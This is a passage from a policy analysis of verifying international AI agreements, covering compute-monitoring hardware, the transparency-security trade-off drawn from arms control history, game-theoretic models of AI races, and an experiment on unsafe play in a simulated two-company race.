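Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. A persistent 10% error across 100,000 H100s could hide about 88 million chip-hours in a year, more than the 69 million needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore need more accurate power measurements, or other evidence to combine with them.

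| Component | What already exists | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Features in some commercial chips | Protection against a state that holds the chips; support for the largest models |
| Recomputation | Published tests of DiFR on models such as Llama 3.1 8B | Training runs, and a cluster that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Detailed designs, and Amodo's unfinished pilot | Proof that the taps cover every connection |
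| Memory wipes | Initial experiments on H200s | Faster wiping of disks |
| A complete system under attack | Lucid's plan for 16 chips | The attack itself, then expansion to thousands of chips |

Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system would not be good enough for a treaty. It also cites an Amodo assessment that found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but much less on turning them into secure equipment. Work on securing the trusted cluster was behind schedule, and nobody had begun testing recomputation against determined attackers.

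### Who would trust the chips?

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. A Chinese inspector might wonder whether a chip contains a hidden function that sends information to the United States. An American inspector might doubt that a chip still works as designed after a year in a Chinese data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues finding that no single technique can rule out hidden changes by a highly capable adversary. Software updates cannot repair such changes once the chip is in use.

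This distrust has already affected trade. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. In July, while the bill was pending, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing timed location checks in 2026.

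A chip that reports its location could help enforce an agreement that China had signed, but it would also help the United States enforce export controls that China opposes. China would probably accept such a chip more readily if Chinese engineers had helped design it and could check every message it sent.

One response is to publish the designs of the verification devices so that both sides can study them. Participants at the AViD workshop suggested open designs for sensors, which could build confidence that a sensor reveals only what both sides agreed to share. The two sides could also manufacture the devices together, which is far more realistic for a simple tap than for an advanced AI chip that only a few factories can make. Even then, each side would have to confirm that the finished device matches the design.

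To help detect altered devices, the manufacturer can produce more than the data centre needs, and the other side can randomly choose which to take apart and which to install. The sampling formula gives the chance of opening at least one altered device, but the inspectors still have to recognize the alteration. If every device has the same hidden function, it doesn't matter which ones they open.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a light signal in two, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the checker. The operator can compute the hashes itself to confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The same components prevent the operator from interfering with the checker's copy. Cankaya extends the idea by having processors from separate supply chains repeat the same calculation,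 so that differing results would expose a fault or a hidden change in one of them. Each side would then rely mainly on digital devices it had made itself and on simple optical parts that both could inspect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using several independent layers, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures are independent, together they catch it 87.5% of the time. This figure doesn't hold if all three depend on the same chip or secret key, since one flaw could disable all of them. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If three independent layers each have a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest operator, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

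Cankaya thinks the checker has an advantage because a state that cheats but wants to remain in an agreement must avoid being caught even once. That advantage matters less if the state expects to win the race before anyone can respond.

A developer or state could also cheat in a data centre it has not declared. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system cannot verify what happens on undeclared chips. Taps and recomputation have the same limit, so states would still need to track chip sales and search for hidden sites.

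## What does verification reveal to a competitor?

Inspectors who count chips, copy network traffic or interview staff learn more than whether a party followed a rule. If the extra information reaches a rival, the rival can use it to catch up or attack. A party may therefore refuse inspection even when it is following the rule. This is the transparency-security trade-off, which political scientists have studied mainly in arms control.

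### Enough openness for a deal, but not too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they all agreed to arm less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in to verify its compliance, but that states often refuse because the inspectors would see too much.

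In their model, one state might secretly build weapons. The other monitors it and can respond with war or its own arms build-up. A deal can hold only if the monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't expose so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Leaving out a discount factor for delay, monitoring deters cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

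Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort. S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding a conflict or race, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the monitor catches it or because its new weapons become known.

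Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitor needs at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the monitor needs about 63%. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detection would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. A deal is then possible if the chance of success is 10%, but not if it is 20%. Rapid AI progress could rule out a deal in the same way, because a secret project would need less time to succeed.

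Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. The inspected state could then allow as much inspection as it took to satisfy the other side.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections could therefore reveal how he was protected, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI developer that refuses to open its training records may likewise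 be protecting its methods, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arises in important rivalries, but the cases don't show how often it decides the outcome. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman respond that domestic opponents of a deal are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections they demand would expose too much.

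### Is AI too widespread to inspect?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might find. The paper examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and the table gives some examples.

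| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: states agreed limits | Warships: states agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites after 1970: states agreed almost no limits |

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Within a decade the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart. Spacecraft became harder to classify, because one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the 1978 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators frequently asked for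 the ban to include the American Space Shuttle.

Vaynman and Volpe class AI as a technology that has many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so inspectors would have to examine how they work inside. The same algorithms could also reveal secrets about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they may use AI instead of what they may possess. Under such an agreement, however, a state would discover a violation only after the harm was done.

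Coe and Vaynman's prediction about AI concerns military applications and extends findings from other technologies. If a rule limits the size of all training runs, inspectors do not need to know which runs are military. They mention a similar option that the great powers had between the world wars, which was to ban all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. A ban would have made cheating easier to spot but might have damaged their economies too much. A limit on training would do similar but milder damage, since it would also stop harmless large runs.

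Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about an agreement not to build superintelligence. They expect that building it would require the largest data centres, which would distinguish the project from most civilian AI. The economy also cannot depend on superintelligence before it exists. States could keep the training sites away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would see little else of value. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start separating AI facilities from other sensitive equipment now. Katzke and Futerman think states would probably accept some exposure because the benefits of an agreement would be so large.

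Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the projects would be harder to identify if developers could train across many sites or with much less compute. Inspectors looking for a forbidden project could also see valuable methods and customer data, because the companies most likely to attempt superintelligence already sell AI and use their chips for both research and serving customers. A government that doubted the danger of superintelligence would have little reason to accept this exposure.

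### What can leak, and to whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is most concerned with protecting models, data and code from theft. A competitor could also benefit from other information that inspectors come across:

- Amount of compute: chip counts and power readings indicate how large a model the developer could train.
- Training methods: inspectors need the code and data to re-run a sample of training. Traffic between chips can also show how the developer divides the work.
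- Architecture: a cluster that re-runs a model's answers has to hold the model.
- Timing of the next model: if a log shows that a 145-day training run began on January 1, a rival can expect it to end in late May.
- Customer volume: the number of fingerprints from a network tap can show roughly how busy a service is, even if nobody reads the messages.
- Security weaknesses: visitors to a data centre may see its guards, cameras and network connections.

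These leaks can expose weakness as well as strength. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state has already revealed anything that would help it, so inspections can only reveal what it would rather hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". British officials worried that France would stop believing their promise to defend it against Germany. An AI developer might similarly want to hide that its next model is late.

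The damage from a leak depends on who receives the information. To check a training limit, an inspector may need the full job logs. The rival needs a verdict and some idea of its reliability, and the public may only need to know that the inspection took place. But these audiences can overlap. If the inspectors work for a rival government, that government could learn everything they see. When an auditor such as METR publishes a redacted report, competitors learn whatever the public does.

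Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. Each country could then check the evidence itself, but would also learn a great deal about the other's AI industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it encounters.

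A rival can also work out things that nobody meant to disclose. Suppose inspectors announce that they had to account for 92% of a developer's chip-hours over a year to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100-class chips. If those are the remaining 8%, the rival can calculate that the developer has about 100,000 chips.

### Five claims compared

| Claim | What it contributes to restraint | What it discloses about standing | Can anyone check it today? |
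|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed a safety procedure | Reassures rivals that it did not save time by skipping the work | Little, although the dates may hint at a release | Partly, if the developer opens its records and staff to an auditor |
| No training run exceeded a limit | Shows that nobody gained an advantage from a larger run | An upper bound on the largest run | Only for declared runs, with the developer's cooperation |
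| A cluster only serves an approved model | Shows that its chips are not secretly training another model | Which model the cluster runs, and perhaps how much customers use it | Not against a determined state; companies are preparing small pilots |
| A model got a certain score on a dangerous-capability test | Can trigger precautions that the parties agreed in advance | How capable the model is in that area, and perhaps more generally | Yes for released models; for others, if the developer gives access |
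| The developer or state holds a certain amount of compute | Helps inspectors detect undeclared work | How much it could train and how many customers it could serve | Roughly from public sources; more precisely from the owner's records |

The safety procedure probably offers competing companies the best trade-off, because it reassures rivals while revealing few secrets. It is less reassuring to a state that fears what its rival could do with a powerful model, however carefully the model was tested.

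The claim about total compute reveals the most to a competitor, and inspectors need it to verify the training limit. A competitor could accept the inspectors' verdict without seeing the total, but only if it trusted them. Concealment could also leave the inspectors with a false figure, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

A complete recording of network traffic would not by itself verify a claim that an approved model is in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the recording as raw evidence, so inspectors may still need access to the model itself.

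### How much can one answer reveal?

Information theory measures in bits how much an answer reduces uncertainty. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a rival's compute is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units. The answer "below 5" rules out half the range and conveys 1 bit. A figure to the nearest 0.1 picks out one of about 100 values, which conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

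A one-bit answer can still matter a great deal if the limit lies near the frontier. Suppose the developer that receives the answer has 4.9 units of compute and, before the inspection, puts the chance that its rival has more at 51%. If it learns that the rival has less than 5, that chance falls to 2%. The developer can then be almost certain that it leads, though it doesn't know by how much. It is disputed whether this would make it relax or hurry.

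If the limit were 9.9 instead, a verdict of "below the limit" would convey only 0.014 bits and leave the chance that the rival was ahead at about 50%. A limit that high would protect secrets well because almost everyone would comply with it anyway. A stricter limit is more likely to hold the leaders back, but for the same reason its verdicts are more likely to identify them.

A rival could also learn more by combining yes-or-no answers. If it could choose a new threshold each time, seven answers would locate the developer's compute to within 0.1 units. Regulators who lower a limit every year could accidentally reveal some of this information, so an agreement should restrict which questions inspectors may answer as well as how detailed each answer may be.

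### Protections and what they cost

Inspectors can limit leaks by reporting only whether a party complied. In the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept them at its own sites. Its later proposal included a sensor at one missile factory to identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit changes like this with making the treaty possible.

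But a yes-or-no verdict does not show how close a developer came to the limit. If the inspectors' measurements have an error of 10%, a developer measured at 4.9 units could easily have exceeded a limit of 5, while one measured at 2 almost certainly did not. The inspectors would report both as compliant. The rival also cannot recheck the evidence if someone later discovers a new way to cheat.

Delaying the disclosure of logs also protects a developer, because a log is much less useful to competitors after the model it describes has been released. Harack and colleagues leave the length of the delay for states to negotiate. But waiting uses up the time in which a rival can usefully discover cheating. If that time is six months, as in one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a three-month delay takes half of it. Recording cryptographic fingerprints of the logs immediately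 would stop the developer from changing them during the delay, but it would not recover the lost time.

Aggregation, or reporting one total for several sites or developers, hides individual figures better when there are many participants. If an inspector publishes the combined compute of two developers, each can subtract its own share and learn the other's exactly. With ten developers in the total, each learns much less about any one of the others. But a larger group also makes it harder to tell whether one developer has grown suspiciously fast, because another may have shrunk.

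Under managed access, the parties agree on what inspectors may see, take away and report. A developer might let inspectors count chips but not read its code, and might cover equipment unrelated to the claim. The covers could also hide a violation. This risk is greatest where the secret and the possible violation are in the same place, as they were in Saddam Hussein's palaces. To reduce it, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors could examine a container and set up monitoring before a military moved it to a secret location.

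A trusted intermediary could inspect everything and tell the rival only whether the inspected party complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would in principle remove the trade-off. In practice, either side may suspect the intermediary of favouring the other or of having spies on its staff. An organization that holds every leading developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could concentrate information and power, and recommends limiting inspections to large-scale computing.

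The jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could take over much of the intermediary's role. The developer would supply its model and records, the other side would supply its tests, and neither would see what the other had put in. The tests need to be secret because a developer that has read a test can train its model to pass it. But if the developer cannot read the test, the other side could secretly use it to answer a question the two sides had not agreed on, such as whether the developer's model is better than its own. Harack and colleagues call for research into ways to prove that a private test does only what its owner has declared, though they accept that such proofs may never be perfect.

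## Can knowing a rival's capability make the race more dangerous?

Leaked information about who is ahead can do harm even if the rival copies nothing, because a developer that learns how close the race is may change how carefully it works. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reported what they called a surprising result, that danger increases as the teams in a race learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A journal published their model in 2016, and many later models of AI races extend or challenge it. The result is narrower than it sounds, and it concerns only capability, which is not the main thing that verification is meant to reveal.

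### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

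A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 10, that seldom makes up for a gap in capability, but when µ is 0.5, it outweighs any possible gap.

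Armstrong and colleagues compare three scenarios. They look for a Nash equilibrium in each one, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose the same safety level and each wins 1/n of the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team's AI is more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

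If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes risks to have a chance. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is its capability divided by k, capped at 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even that team has low capability.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap Δ between the top two. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where e is the enmity between teams. This is just low enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, and a win would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to try.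 With a smaller gap, the leader would have to take more risk to stay ahead.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster.

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own (private information) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)k] if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's (public information) | 1 − µ/[(n + 1)e] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[(n + 1)e] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[(n + 1)eµⁿ] |

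### Two races with opposite rankings

The table below applies these formulas to two races between two teams.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the race with e = 1, k is 2, so the private risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33%. The public risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%. In the race with e = 0.5, k is 1.5, which is more than µ, so the private risk is 1 − 2/4.5, or 56%. The public risk is again 42%.

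The public risk is the same in both cases because, for a given number of teams, it depends only on the ratio of µ to e. The private risk depends on how capable the winner is likely to be. The better of two teams has an average capability of 2µ/3, so when µ falls from 2 to 1, the winner's average capability falls from 1.33 to 0.67. Enmity falls too, which makes a team of any given capability more careful, but not enough to offset the drop in capability, and the winner's average safety falls from 67% to 44%.

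With e = 0.5, private information is more dangerous than public information when µ is below about 1.67 and less dangerous above that. With e = 1, private information is never more dangerous. Public information is much more dangerous when the range of capabilities is wide, because its risk comes from close races, which only require two teams to be near each other. The risk with private information comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if every team is weak. At e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

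The claim that ignorance is safest therefore depends on the scenario in which teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their models constantly, and no inspection regime could remove that knowledge. For verification, the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and the model gives no general answer about which is safer.

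### When luck can decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity for a race between two states, but give each state a chance of winning that depends on its score k (capability minus safety):

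chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

Luck makes close races much safer. Under these payoffs, two exactly matched states that know they are matched each have a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 0.9, they take no risks if m is 2.2 or lower. Their safety level is 37% if m is 6 and 11% if m is 20, and it approaches zero, the 2013 model's result, as luck disappears.

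Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners probably wouldn't help, while states that discover a narrow gap cut corners more. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. With the same µ and e, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is public or private, so the disadvantage of public information should shrink again when m becomes extremely high.

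They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily to build one, and went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

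It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. If developers can predict how much training with more compute will improve a model, a lead in compute is more likely to decide the race. Decisiveness is lower if a follower can overtake with one good idea. Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause also includes uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. They similarly find that certainty encourages racing and that moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases.

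In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. This only weakly supports their own version of the model, since a company might invest in safety for many other reasons. They also advised readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

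Knowing who is ahead is not the only source of danger in their analysis. In the basic version, only the winner's safety matters. But a losing state may run dangerous tests of its own, so they also consider races in which the loser's safety counts. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both states' safety counts equally, e is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, their safety levels are 45% lower than in the basic version, unless the basic levels had already reached the maximum of 1. Risk also rises in simulations with public information.

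### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, sorted by how far the laggard was behind and whether the gap was public.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

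The missile race began with a bluff in October 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. In the model, a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

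Later events fit the model less well. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, most of them built after it discovered that it was well ahead. The Manhattan Project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Albert Einstein, however, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Discovering a wide gap may keep a state from starting a race but not be enough to stop one already under way.

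The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close in capability. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he raised it after the launch. After a failed attempt in December, the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly completed a nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how advanced the programme was and did not race to match it.

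Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that are clearly far behind the nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful technology. Argentina and Brazil could probably have built a bomb but didn't think a race worth the risk. North Korea chose differently, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

The four cases show how the model might apply, but they don't test it, because there is only one case for each combination and most of the evidence concerns how fast states built things, not how much safety they gave up. The treaty is also a poor example of the effect of public knowledge alone, because it includes inspections, shared technology and the threat of retaliation. It may be better evidence that an agreement with checks can work, but the model doesn't include agreements.

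### What this means for verification

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing evaluation results before a release could alert competitors to a coming product and make them rush their own. It suggests setting high reporting thresholds so that developers don't have to share detailed results.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) argues that if researchers such as Emery-Xu are right about race dynamics, governments may well want to classify or at least control information about early signs of dangerous capabilities. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information more dangerous than private only when decisiveness is high. In other races, secrecy might lead a laggard to take risks that it would have avoided if it had known how far behind it was.

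A larger problem is that both models make capability public but never safety conduct. No team promises a level of safety, checks whether a rival has kept to one, or responds to a violation. In a Nash equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how the others will behave given what it knows. When capabilities are public, a team would therefore learn nothing new from a truthful report on a rival's safety. The mistaken suspicion that can start a race in an assurance game does not arise. Real competitors lack this foresight, and experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) study how people respond to a rival's choices.

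When capabilities are private, a detailed safety report could reveal the capability it was meant to keep secret. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, so anyone who learned that its safety level was 0.4 could work out that its capability was 0.8. A report that the team had met a minimum of 0.3 would show only that its capability was at least 0.6. These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict what would happen, because teams that knew such reports were coming would choose their safety levels differently.

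Adding an agreement to the 2013 model shows what a compliance check could contribute. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and promise to keep their safety levels at 1. If both keep the promise, the leader wins and there is no disaster. But if the capability gap is Δ, the runner-up could win by secretly lowering its safety to just under 1 − Δ. It would then get almost 1 − Δ instead of 1 − e, so it gains by cheating whenever Δ is smaller than e. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the runner-up would gain by cheating in 75% of races.

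Making competitors' standing in the race public makes the cheating easier, because the runner-up knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. A check that caught the violation in time to block that win would remove the temptation and reduce the risk of disaster from 42% to 0%. Leaks about standing therefore do the most harm in close races without a reliable check on conduct. This danger is a reason both to strengthen such checks and to limit what they disclose.

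### If openness reduces enmity

Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity fixed when they compare the effects of what teams know, but they also recommend reducing it, for example by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They note in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. Secrecy could therefore lower the danger by limiting what teams know about each other, but also raise it by increasing enmity.

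Under the formulas, for example, with two teams, an enmity (e) of 1 and µ = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If openness also reduced enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 23%. If enmity fell only to about 0.76, the risk would stay at 33%. Openness could also increase enmity if inspections exposed a programme that frightened the other side.

A rival's victory is frightening partly because it is uncertain what the rival would do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies games in which only one state knows whether it would violate another's sovereignty if it gained a decisive advantage from AI, and it tries to convince the other that it would not. It can do so by restricting its own future options or by making sacrifices. If the other state believed it, enmity would be lower even though neither had disclosed any capabilities.

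The danger also depends on how bad it is to lose the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining verification with a guaranteed share of the benefits for the loser, so that monitoring doesn't prompt a trailing state to make a last-minute sprint. This guarantee would have much the same effect as lowering e in the 2013 model. The paper supports its prediction of a sprint with a verbal argument and doesn't derive it from its equations.

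### When conduct is the hidden fact

Two models from 2026 come closer to representing compliance. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster continues as long as either is advancing. A firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. It can't tell when the rival stopped, so it learns about the rival's compliance but little about its capability.

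If firms take too long on average to notice that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and meanwhile remains exposed to the risk the rival is creating. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Evidence of a rival's conduct therefore reduces the danger, a result the 2013 model could not produce.

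However, when each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops, and trust is at an intermediate level, the first increases in detection speed can do harm. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof, so it may prefer to let the other stop first when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. Further increases in speed restore the early stop. If trust is low, the firms in every equilibrium race until disaster strikes.

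In the other model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms uses its rival's capability to judge whether the rival is complying with their agreement. The firms can adjust their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Getting ahead of the safety research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to keep pace with the research, each threatening to race if it sees the other pull ahead. But a firm sees its rival's internal models only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys them, and a long lag encourages cheating, as slow detection does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

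The longest lag the arrangement can survive depends on the risk of disaster. The following figures use the profit and discount values from one of their examples, and assume that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and that the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms race however short the lag. Pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time at a rate of 0.6, up to about 0.35 at 0.8, and any lag at 1 or above. Racing remains a possible equilibrium at every lag, so visibility makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

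These firms start exactly level and know it, which is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model from *Racing to the Precipice*. The teams in that model choose only once, whereas these firms can hold back because they keep watching each other and can respond to what they see. Information about capability that is dangerous in a single contest can therefore sustain an agreement when the contest continues.

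Neither of these models includes the harm a party suffers from being observed. Gan models an agreement to pause AI that also depends on detecting secret progress. That model includes the resources spent on monitoring but omits the damage to a country's security when inspectors see too much. Coe and Vaynman's arms control model includes that damage, but the danger is that the inspecting state will attack, not that it will take fewer safety precautions. To find out whether inspections would make a close AI race less dangerous, a model would need inspections that reveal a rival's conduct and its position in the race at the same time, and rivals who respond to both.

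## Do people and developers cut safety when a rival is close?

Race models assume that competitors work out their best move. Experiments can test how people actually respond to a rival, and developers' written policies show how companies say they would respond. In experiments, people react more clearly to a rival's careless move than to being behind.

### People in a two-company race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which turns the race model of Han and colleagues into a game for paid volunteers. They recruited people online, and 340 completed the game, each playing a company in a race against one other person.

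In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps. If both played safe, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both played unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

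A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

A narrow lead was very valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe earns 59 points, including half the prize. With a single unsafe move, the player would win the whole prize and finish with 110.4 points, but would have a 10% chance of losing all 110.4 points, for an average of about 99. If both players make one unsafe move in the same round, they tie again and average only 54.

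The data did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round the shares of unsafe moves were 56.4% and 55.8%, respectively. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict their unsafe moves, but found no significant relationship. After seeing how the first two groups behaved, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. In that group 64% of moves were unsafe, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

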